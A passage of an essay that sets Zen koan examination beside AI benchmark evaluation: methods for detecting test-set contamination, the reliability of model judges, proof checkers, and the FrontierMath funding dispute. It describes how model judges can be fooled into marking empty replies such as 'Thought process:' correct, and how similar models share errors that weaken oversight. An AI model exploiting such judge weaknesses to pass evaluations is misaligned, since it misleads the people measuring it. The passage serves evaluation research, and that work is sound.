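Lan and colleagues also present the score as a measure of how severe the contamination is, but it depends heavily on the number of questions. One of their contaminated models got 28 percent of the originals and 18 percent of the reference problems right in both a sample of 50 questions and a sample of 100, yet its score was 0.58 with 50 questions and 0.79 with 100. The gap between the two percentages, 10 points in both samples, is a better guide to severity.

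Small samples can therefore hide real contamination. Scoring the same model's answers as right or wrong took 200 to 500 questions to give a convincing result. Using the probabilities the model assigned to the correct answers gave a strong result with 50 to 100. A fourth measure counts how often the model's immediate answer agrees with the one it gives after reasoning. It doesn't require an answer key, but at 100 questions it still gave 0.5, the score expected for a clean model, and it took about 1,000 to show the contamination clearly.

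### Audits of released models

In an appendix, Lan and colleagues apply the probe to models with unknown exposure to the test sets of GSM8K and MATH. For MATH, they use a 500-problem subset called MATH-500. The table gives the results for right and wrong answers.

| Model and test | Originals | Reference set | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GSM8K | 55.7% | 53.0% | 0.855 |
| GPT-4o, MATH-500 | 38.0% | 32.9% | 0.984 |
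| GPT-5.1, GSM8K | 54.9% | 53.7% | 0.550 |
| GPT-5.1, MATH-500 | 39.6% | 37.6% | 0.549 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, GSM8K | 29.7% | 28.1% | 0.617 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, MATH-500 | 34.0% | 32.4% | 0.520 |

Lan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o was contaminated with both benchmarks. The evidence is strong for MATH-500 and weaker for GSM8K, where the gap is under 3 points and the measure of agreement with the reasoned answer gave only 0.79. They say they can't explain why GPT-5.1 scored so much lower, and they make no claim about its training data.

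The Qwen results suggest that GPT-5.1 could be contaminated despite its low scores. Qwen2.5-Math also looked nearly clean when judged by its answers, but the probabilities it assigned to the correct answers produced scores of 0.998 or more on both tests. Answers alone may be too coarse to reveal light contamination. For MATH-500, another explanation is that the original answers are easier to guess, perhaps because writers of competition problems prefer answers such as 1 or 2. A newer model, Qwen-3, had nearly the same advantage in first-token probability, 0.088 compared with 0.087. Both models may have seen the problems, or the reference answers may be less predictable for every model.

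The accuracy figures are less open to this objection. If accuracy fell only because new numbers made competition problems harder to solve mentally, Qwen2.5-Math should have lost about as much on MATH-500 as on the training problems. It lost 1.6 points on MATH-500 and 18 on the training problems, so the larger drop probably comes from training.

The commercial models mostly followed the instruction to answer at once. GPT-5.1 complied at least 98.6 percent of the time, and its answers averaged about 11 to 14 characters instead of several hundred. GPT-4o still included some reasoning in 6 or 7 percent of its MATH-500 responses. Lan and colleagues warn that such instructions may become less effective as companies train models more heavily to reason step by step.

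### Finishing the question

An older test is to give a model the beginning of a benchmark question and ask it to continue. A model that reproduces the rest almost word for word was very probably trained on it. A Zen teacher would learn nothing from this test, because the koans are in print and students are supposed to know them.

Another family of tests uses the probabilities that a model assigns to existing text. A popular one, Min-K%, uses only the least probable tokens in a passage. Most words in a school mathematics problem are fairly predictable for any fluent model, but an unusual name or number should have a low probability unless the model has seen the passage before. A related method, DPCC, tests whether the model assigns a higher probability to the original wording than to altered copies.

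Lan and colleagues tried completion and DPCC on Qwen2.5-Math, using the problems it was known to have trained on. For completion, they gave the model the first 40 percent of each question and had it generate 16 continuations.

| Signal | MATH, original | MATH, paraphrased | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best overlap with the real text (1 = identical) | 0.621 | 0.267 | 0.551 | 0.213 |
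| Correct answer in at least one attempt | 38.6% | 19.1% | 39.8% | 17.6% |
| DPCC score (contaminated above 0.85) | 0.730 | 0.191 | 0.420 | 0.062 |

Paraphrasing greatly weakened every signal. DPCC also missed both benchmarks in their original wording at its recommended threshold. A lower threshold would have caught them, but an evaluator would need to know how clean models score to choose that threshold.

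Translation causes similar trouble. When Abbas and colleagues trained models on Arabic versions of MMLU questions, an improved form of Min-K% did worse than guessing on the English originals. Its AUC on MMLU ranged from 0.33 to 0.44. AUC is the probability that the test gives a randomly chosen leaked question a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

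They also shuffled the answer options, hid one of the wrong ones and checked whether the model reproduced a position from the original order. Guessing at random would give 25 percent. Llama reached 64.5 percent after training on half of the translated test, but 45.6 percent after training on all of it. Gemma fell from 32 percent at the lowest exposure to 4.4 percent at the highest. An evaluator who relied on this signal would have judged the most heavily exposed Gemma model to be the least contaminated.

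Abbas and colleagues suggest comparing a model's answers to the same question in English, Arabic and French. After Qwen was trained on half of the Arabic test, the share of questions on which all three answers agreed rose from 9 percent to 79.9 percent. Mistral's agreement rose only modestly, although its English score had improved the most. Agreement doesn't prove memorization, because a model that knows the subject should also give the same answer in every language.

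### Order and surrounding examples

A benchmark posted as a single file also has an order, which is often arbitrary. Oren and colleagues (2023) used this order to look for leaks, and *DVD* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes recall of it as strong evidence of a leak. The evaluator compares the probability the model assigns to the benchmark in its published order with the probabilities it assigns to many shuffled orders. If the model had never seen the file, the chance that the published order would be more probable than all of 99 random shuffles would be 1 in 100.

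This test has an unusually clear false-alarm rate, but only if the published order is arbitrary. A model might assign a higher probability to questions that run from easy to hard, even if it has never seen them before. The test can also miss a leak if the developer shuffled the questions before training, or if the model learned them one at a time from forum posts.

The check that Senatorov and colleagues used to audit their benchmarks looks at the effect of surrounding examples. Its name is CoDeC, and it comes from Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*. Seeing a few examples from an unfamiliar dataset usually helps a model predict the next one, because they reveal the format and style. If the model has already learned the dataset, they tell it little and can disrupt its recall. Write ℓ(*x*) for the average log probability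 of the tokens in an item *x*, and ℓ(*x* | context) for the same quantity when other items come first. The score is the share of items for which the context hurts:

$$S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\ell(x_i\mid\text{context})<\ell(x_i)\big]$$

Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on models with public training data, comparing datasets known to be in that data with datasets published later. CoDeC's AUC was 99.9 percent, compared with 78.5 percent for Min-K%. These figures are for whole datasets, not single questions. The comparison is also between different datasets, so some of the separation could come from differences in style. A second experiment avoids this problem. When the researchers fine-tuned four models on datasets of various kinds, the score for the dataset used rose above 90 percent every time.

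Most unseen datasets score below 20 percent, but some reach 60 percent, for example when their items are so varied that the added examples are just noise. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80 percent as a warning and recommend comparing several models on the same dataset. A hundred items are enough for a rough result, with a margin of error of about 10 points at a score of 50 percent.

In Senatorov and colleagues' audit, Falcon3, a small model, scored highest, with 78.1 percent on GSM8K and 70.8 percent on MATH. Llama 3.2 scored 34.9 and 51.2 percent. None of these scores reaches the warning level, but Falcon3 stands out from the other models. All five models scored zero on a version of GSM8K that redefined arithmetic but kept the same stories. The added definitions probably made the examples helpful again, so a low score doesn't show that every part of a question is new to the model.

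CoDeC also does not reliably distinguish a leak from permitted training. Zawalski and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on some MMLU questions got high CoDeC scores on other, unseen MMLU questions. A model trained on only the training portions of GSM8K and MATH might therefore get a high CoDeC score on the test portions. Falcon3's figures are a reason to investigate, but not evidence that anyone broke the rules.

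### How much the answers vary

A monk who knows only one gesture will keep repeating it. In 2024, Dong and colleagues proposed a method called CDD that uses a similar sign to detect memorization in models. It samples many answers to the same question and measures how far they differ from the model's most probable answer. If nearly all of them are close to that answer, CDD classifies the question as memorized.

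Lan and colleagues argue that low variance is a poor sign of memorization in models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. They say this training encourages varied reasoning, so a model could reach a memorized answer by many routes. They also object that the evidence for CDD came mostly from programming tasks, where strict syntax limits how much answers can differ. Reinforcement learning might also make a model settle on one successful style, in which case CDD would flag its answers to new questions as memorized too.

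Liang and colleagues' method, DVD, instead treats unusually high variance as evidence of contamination by altered questions. They reason that a model with a partial memory of a question will follow that memory in some answers and drift from it in others. For each sampled answer, DVD adds up the log probabilities of the least probable tokens and divides by the answer's length. It then calculates the variance of this figure across the answers.

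If a share π of the answers comes from memory (*M*) and the rest are unguided (*U*), with means μ and variances σ², the total variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}=\pi\sigma_M^2+(1-\pi)\sigma_U^2+\pi(1-\pi)(\mu_M-\mu_U)^2$$

Suppose that memorized and non-memorized answers each have a variance of 1 and that their means are 4 units apart. The total variance is then 1 if none of the answers come from memory, 5 if half do, and 1 again if all do.

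The formula suggests how CDD and DVD could both be right in different cases. A model that has memorized an answer firmly will repeat it, while one with a patchy memory will alternate between recalling it and not. But an evaluator usually doesn't know how firmly a model has memorized a question, so neither high nor low variance is a reliable sign of memorization by itself.

Liang and colleagues tested DVD on Qwen and Llama models with up to 32 billion parameters, which they had fine-tuned on altered versions of two benchmarks. On the general reasoning benchmark, DVD's AUC was up to 0.22 higher than the best competing method's. However, some of the altered questions had new numbers and new answers, so a model trained on them may have learned a method for solving the problem, which Lan and colleagues wouldn't count as contamination.

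DVD, Min-K%, CoDeC and the order test all need token probabilities, which companies often don't provide for their commercial models. Liang and colleagues left closed models out for this reason and because they couldn't train them on chosen questions to create a leak and check whether DVD found it. An evaluator who gets a suspicious result from a commercial model has the same problem, because the error rates come from open models whose exposure the researchers controlled or knew.

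## Who judges the answer

In the eleventh case of *The Gateless Barrier*, Zhaozhou, the master of the "Mu" koan, walks into a hermit's hut and calls out, "Anybody in?" The hermit raises his fist. Zhaozhou remarks that the water is too shallow for a ship to anchor, and leaves. He again calls out the same words at a hermit's hut, and the response is the same raised fist. This time he praises the man's freedom to give and take away, to kill and give life, and makes a full bow.

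A scorer with an answer key would have to give both fists the same mark. Wumen, who compiled the collection, asks why Zhaozhou approved only one. He says that anyone who thinks one hermit was better than the other doesn't yet have the eye for this study, and neither does anyone who thinks there was no difference.

The American Zen teacher Robert Aitken points out in his commentary *Wu-men kuan, Case 11* that the Chinese text may describe one hermit rather than two. In *The Gateless Gate* (1934), an English version by Nyogen Senzaki and Paul Reps, Zhaozhou visits the same monk twice, a few days apart. Aitken also doubts that Zhaozhou really preferred either response. He cites his teacher Yamada Koun's suggestion that Zhaozhou must have glanced at each hermit's face to see how he took the abuse or the praise. On this reading, Zhaozhou was using the verdict as a kind of checking question, not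 marking the same answer inconsistently. But readers who have only the raised fist to go on still can't work out the verdict themselves and have to trust Zhaozhou.

### How Zen teachers are authorized

An earlier teacher gives each Rinzai teacher the authority to judge answers. Sharf's *Sanbokyodan* (1995), a study of a modern lay Zen movement, explains that Rinzai reserves its certificate of succession, *inka*, for those who finish the entire koan course. The course takes fifteen to twenty years, and only a handful of the thousands of priests who train in Rinzai monasteries complete it. In Soto, by contrast, monks routinely receive transmission documents after a few years, when they are ready to run a temple.

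The Rinzai system is circular because a judge qualifies by passing the test he will later give. If a teacher authorized a student who had only learned the accepted responses, that student could go on to authorize others whose responses matched his own. As a made-up example, if each generation had a 5 percent chance of making this mistake and nobody ever corrected one, a line of seven generations would have about a 70 percent chance (0.95 to the seventh power) of containing none. Even a fairly careful system can go wrong if its only check is the previous judge.

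Rinzai has some other checks. According to *Capping-Phrase Practice in Japanese Rinzai Zen*, gifted teachers sometimes train under several masters, and a head temple may ask a teacher from the Inzan school to take over a Takuju monastery, or the reverse. Before teaching, a monk who has finished the koans is also meant to leave the monastery for some years, hide that he is a monk and do unrelated work, so that his insight can mature in ordinary life. But nobody examines him when he comes back. According to Zen lore, the founder of Daitoku-ji lived among beggars under a Kyoto bridge for twenty years.

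Professions such as medicine are circular too, since doctors examine future doctors, but whether patients recover or die provides a check that is independent of the examiners. Zen's nearest equivalent is the student's later character, and by that measure teachers' verdicts don't look especially reliable. Thomas Kirchner, in his foreword to *Sitting with Koans* (Loori, 2006), writes that every experienced practitioner knows people who are far advanced in koans but show little spiritual growth, and others who are obviously mature but never connect with the koans, sometimes even after completing them all.

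### What the teacher is judging

Sharf doubts that teachers are judging a private experience. In a passage that Hori quotes, he calls the koan genre "a highly sophisticated form of scriptural exegesis", and says that solving a koan traditionally required extensive knowledge of Buddhist doctrine and classical Zen verse. In his study of the Sanbokyodan, he describes awakening as a form of knowledge and a way of acting. A monk acquires it through long physical discipline and study, and must be able to display it in public. Stephenson (2005), in *The Koan as Ritual Performance*, likewise argues that koans belong to the ritual life of Zen, and that psychological and textual approaches give only a limited understanding of them.

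*The Rhetoric of Experience and the Study of Religion* (Sharf, 2000) traces the modern emphasis on Zen experience to D. T. Suzuki and his school friend Nishida, who had both read the American psychologist William James. The two Japanese words for "experience" are also modern, coined to translate Western books.

Sharf's most important argument is that eminent teachers disagree about who has reached awakening, when they should mostly agree if "awakening" names a specific inner state that trained people can recognize. Teachers in the older Zen schools reject the awakenings that the Sanbokyodan certifies. Meditation teachers in Southeast Asia all accept the same scriptural distinction between concentration, which brings special powers, and insight, which brings liberation, but they disagree bitterly about which techniques and states belong to each. They tend to call their own method insight and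 their rivals' method concentration. Sharf concludes that Buddhist communities actually judge awakening by public criteria, such as a person's lineage, the practice that led to the experience and the person's behavior afterward.

Hori replies by drawing on his thirteen years in Rinzai monasteries and training halls. He reports that very few of his fellow monks at Daitoku-ji were intellectuals or learned in Buddhism, so passing a first koan can't depend on scholarship. He holds that insight into a koan comes first and makes intellectual understanding possible. He also objects to concluding that an idea is empty because people have used it for political ends. Race and gender have been used that way too, and nobody concludes that they are empty concepts. In *Teaching and Learning in the Rinzai Zen Monastery*, he cites the slogan that what is good for General Motors is good for the United States,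 which is plainly self-serving but may also be true in some periods.

This answers the historical argument well, but it doesn't explain why the judges disagree. Hori's testimony about unlearned monks is evidence against exegesis but not against performance, since a monk can learn to perform without reading much. Sharf's evidence of disagreement shows that the judges' verdicts are unreliable, but the condition they are judging could still be real and hard to recognize. Doctors disagreed about many real diseases before they had laboratory tests. Nishida's case fits either view, since his teacher passed him on "Mu" without his feeling much delight.

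Hori also suggests that memorization can lead to insight. When he taught logic as a graduate student, he found that undergraduates who had memorized the basic formulas could "just see" the solutions, while those who tried to reason their way through without memorizing them were mystified. He thinks the imitation and repetition in monastic training eventually produce insight in a similar way. If so, a monk who gives a borrowed reply today may give the same reply with insight next year, and his teacher would then be right to accept it.

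### Certificates in the Sanbokyodan

Rinzai teachers keep their verdicts in the interview room, so outsiders can't study them. Yasutani Hakuun, a priest who had broken with the Soto school, founded the Sanbokyodan in 1954 to bring awakening to lay people, and the movement made its verdicts public. Its teachers accept only a credible report of awakening as a solution to the koan "Mu". A student who passes takes part in a ceremony of thanks, receives a signed card with the character for "Mu" and is encouraged to describe the experience in the movement's magazine.

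Awakenings were frequent. Yasutani recognized five at a five-day retreat in Hawaii in 1962, and a student of Yamada, who succeeded Yasutani in 1970, called the training hall a "kensho machine". After awakening, students went through 600 to 700 further koans in about five years, often one per interview, without capping phrases or essays.

In December 1985 a former student of Philip Kapleau, a well-known American teacher who had broken with Yasutani in 1967, wrote to Yamada to ask about Kapleau's credentials. Yamada answered publicly in January 1986 that Kapleau had never finished his koans or received *inka*. Kapleau replied that he had finished them all and that Yasutani had given him permission to teach, though he admitted he was not a formal successor. Sharf reports both versions and doesn't say who was right about the koans. Koan study leaves so little evidence that two students of the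 same master could disagree about whether one of them had completed it.

Two years later Yamada ruled that only he could confirm an awakening. Teachers abroad could make a first judgment, but the student then had to come to him as soon as possible. After Yamada died in 1989, his successor, Kubota Akira, kept tight control. Aitken, by then the only foreigner with full succession from Yamada, learned that Japanese leaders, one of them clearly his junior, would have to reexamine the successors he chose. He called this "untenable", and his organization eventually separated from the Sanbokyodan.

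Reports of awakenings in the magazine fell sharply once Yamada was gone. Attendance at retreats may have dropped a little, but not enough to explain this. Sharf suggests that the leaders may have been approving fewer awakenings because each one created another potential teacher, and they already had more than they could control. Kubota may instead have had a higher standard, or students may have made less progress without Yamada. We can't tell from the number of certificates which explanation is right, just as we can't tell whether a model got worse when its score falls after a change of judge.

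The Sanbokyodan is also unusual. Sharf himself stresses how far it departs from monastic Zen, for example by holding short retreats and publicly celebrating a student's first pass. Its quarrels show what can happen when awakenings confer authority in a growing organization, but they are weaker evidence of how a Rinzai teacher judges a monk he has seen every day for a year.

### A test nobody seems to have run

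No one appears to have published a blind test of Zen teachers' verdicts. Yamada's reconfirmations weren't blind, because he knew another teacher had already approved the student. Hori's comparison between koans and wine suggests such a test, because researchers can pour wine into unmarked glasses and see whether experts still agree.

For koans, two teachers from different lineages could separately interview the same students without knowing anything about them. Some of the students would have passed the koan under a third teacher, and others would be actors who had rehearsed the 1916 answer book. The researchers would have to correct the result for chance, because teachers reject almost everything. If two teachers each rejected 95 percent of responses at random, they would still agree about 90.5 percent of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). Cohen's kappa makes this correction. With *p*ₒ for the observed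 agreement and *p*ₑ for the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Teachers who agreed on 95 percent of responses could have a kappa of only about 0.47.

Two teachers from the same lineage might agree closely only because both learned the same accepted response. Including the actors tests for this. If the teachers agreed with each other but also passed the actors, they would only be recognizing the script. The experiment is unlikely to happen because interviews are customarily private, and many teachers would say that a response given to a stranger for research isn't a response to a koan.

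### Answer keys and human experts

AI evaluators can test their judges by giving the same answers to several of them and comparing the marks. The simplest judge is an answer key, which always gives the same answer the same mark, regardless of how the model reached it. A key can also be wrong, as OpenAI's engineers found when they reviewed the hidden tests in SWE-bench Verified. A wrong key can accidentally expose recall, as happened when Singh and colleagues' rewriting mistakenly changed the numbers in some problems.

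Human experts can assess work that has no answer key, such as the two AI-written research papers that the original authors graded and rejected. But experts are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another. Benchmark designers therefore need to measure how much experts agree before they can tell whether a cheaper judge is good enough.

### Model judges

The cheaper judge is usually another language model. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2023), Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences between two chatbot answers more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. They also found that model judges can favor whichever answer comes first, and longer answers over shorter ones. An evaluator can reduce the order bias by asking again with the answers reversed. The length bias is harder to remove because a longer answer is sometimes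 better.

Agreement about preferences is a lower standard than agreement about correctness. For HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, doctors wrote criteria for a good reply and GPT-4.1 judged whether each reply met them. When OpenAI compared these judgments with the doctors' own, GPT-4.1 agreed with the doctors better than the average doctor did in five of seven subject areas. The criteria made judging much simpler, since it is easier to check whether a reply tells the patient to call an ambulance than to decide what a good reply should contain.

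Without such help, a model judge has trouble with questions that it can't answer itself. For *No Free Labels* (2025), Krumdick and colleagues had finance professionals write questions and reference answers and mark several models' replies. A weaker judge given the professionals' reference answers agreed with their marks more closely than a stronger judge given references written by a model. This matters for interview-style evaluation, where the judge often has to mark replies to questions it has just invented.

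A judge needs more than a good reference answer to be reliable. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Zhao and colleagues gave model judges a question, the correct answer and a reply with no content, such as a single colon or the words "Thought process:". The judges often marked these replies correct. Unlike Zhaozhou when he approved a raised fist, they had no reason to. Zhao and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by training a judge on empty replies labeled as wrong. Evaluators can check for the same fault by including some empty replies in every batch.

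A more encouraging result comes from the reference sets that Lan and colleagues built for their Zero-CoT Probe. Two models had approved every problem in these sets, and students found 99 percent of a sample correct. That figure measures how often the models were right when they approved a problem, but not how many sound problems they rejected. Such rejections hardly matter when building a reference set, but they would matter a great deal in an exam, where rejecting sound answers lowers the score.

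### Judges that make the same mistakes

Model judges, like two teachers from one lineage, may agree because they share the same errors. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge accepts all 80. If the judge also accepts 2 of the 20 wrong answers, the score is 82 percent. A judge that learned from the same flawed text as the model may share many of its errors. If it accepts 12 of the wrong answers, the score is 92 percent. The judge would look consistent, and a second judge with the same training would confirm its marks.

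In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues measured how far two models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. Model judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them by this measure, even after the researchers accounted for real differences in the tested models' ability. Models' mistakes were also becoming more alike as the models improved, so choosing a judge from a different company may help less than it used to.

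Developers often train one model on text another has written. In *Preference Leakage* (2025), Li and colleagues trained small models on the output of larger ones, then had the larger models judge them. Each judge tended to prefer the models trained on its output. This bias resembles that of a teacher who favors students who use his turns of phrase, and it can occur even when no benchmark question has leaked.

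Shared training data causes another problem when the question has leaked. A judge that has memorized the published solution will correctly accept it in the model's reply, but may mark down an unusual solution that is also correct. Recitation would then score better than original work, as it would with a teacher who accepted only the notebook's gesture. Evaluators can check for this by having experts review a sample of rejected answers as well as accepted ones.

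### Proof checkers

Mathematics has a judge that doesn't depend on anybody's opinion of the reply. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes each step in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that the step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. If *m* = 2*a* and *n* = 2*b*, then

$$m+n=2a+2b=2(a+b)$$

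The kernel only has to check that each expression may replace the one before it, which it can do without understanding what even numbers are or why they matter. Mathematicians therefore need to trust this short program, which many people have examined, rather than the person or model that wrote the proof. For some systems, they can also run a second checker that someone else wrote.

A person still has to read the statement of the theorem. If someone has mistakenly defined "even" so that every number qualifies, the proof assistant's kernel will accept a valid proof of a worthless result, that the sum of any two numbers is even. Someone who knows what the theorem was supposed to say has to check the definitions, but this is usually far less work than checking the proof.

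A proof checker can't help detect memorization because its verdict depends only on the text of the proof, which is also why it is so reliable. If one model works out a proof and another copies the same proof from Lean's public library, the checker receives the same characters and must return the same result. Zhaozhou could respond differently to two identical fists because he could also consider the men who raised them. To find out whether a model recalled a proof, an evaluator needs evidence from outside the proof, such as the date the first proof appeared or a search of the training data.

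Whether a model copied a proof hardly matters to a mathematician, since the proof is still valid, but it does matter to an evaluator who wants to know whether the model can prove the next theorem.

### Judges with a stake in the result

A judge can also have reasons to want a particular verdict. Sharf reports that some Japanese members of the Sanbokyodan thought Yamada too easy on foreigners. He thinks there may be some truth in this, because a student about to go home and open a center could move through the koans faster. Each new center gave the movement another branch. AI developers have a similar interest in high scores, and they often build, fund or run the tests. OpenAI created HealthBench, supplied its model judge and reports its own models' scores on it.

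The best-documented dispute concerns FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI. Epoch kept the problems private to prevent leaks. On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored about 25 percent, while earlier models had scored about 2 percent. The same day, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, which some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known. Epoch then acknowledged that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and that a verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on them. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said that its contract had prevented earlier disclosure, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

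OpenAI denied misusing the access. Nat McAleese, one of its researchers, wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3 in any way. He said it had downloaded the problems for testing long after finalizing the training data, and had looked at o3's results on them only after choosing the version to announce. Nobody has produced evidence against this, but outsiders couldn't check it.

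In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3 and got about 10 percent. There are innocent explanations for the gap between that score and OpenAI's 25 percent. OpenAI had tested an earlier version of the model, probably with much more computing power, and Epoch used a newer set of problems. Epoch's better safeguard was a group of 50 problems whose solutions it withheld from OpenAI. If a model did much worse on those than on equally difficult problems whose solutions OpenAI had, outsiders would have reason to doubt the score without having to take anyone's word for it.
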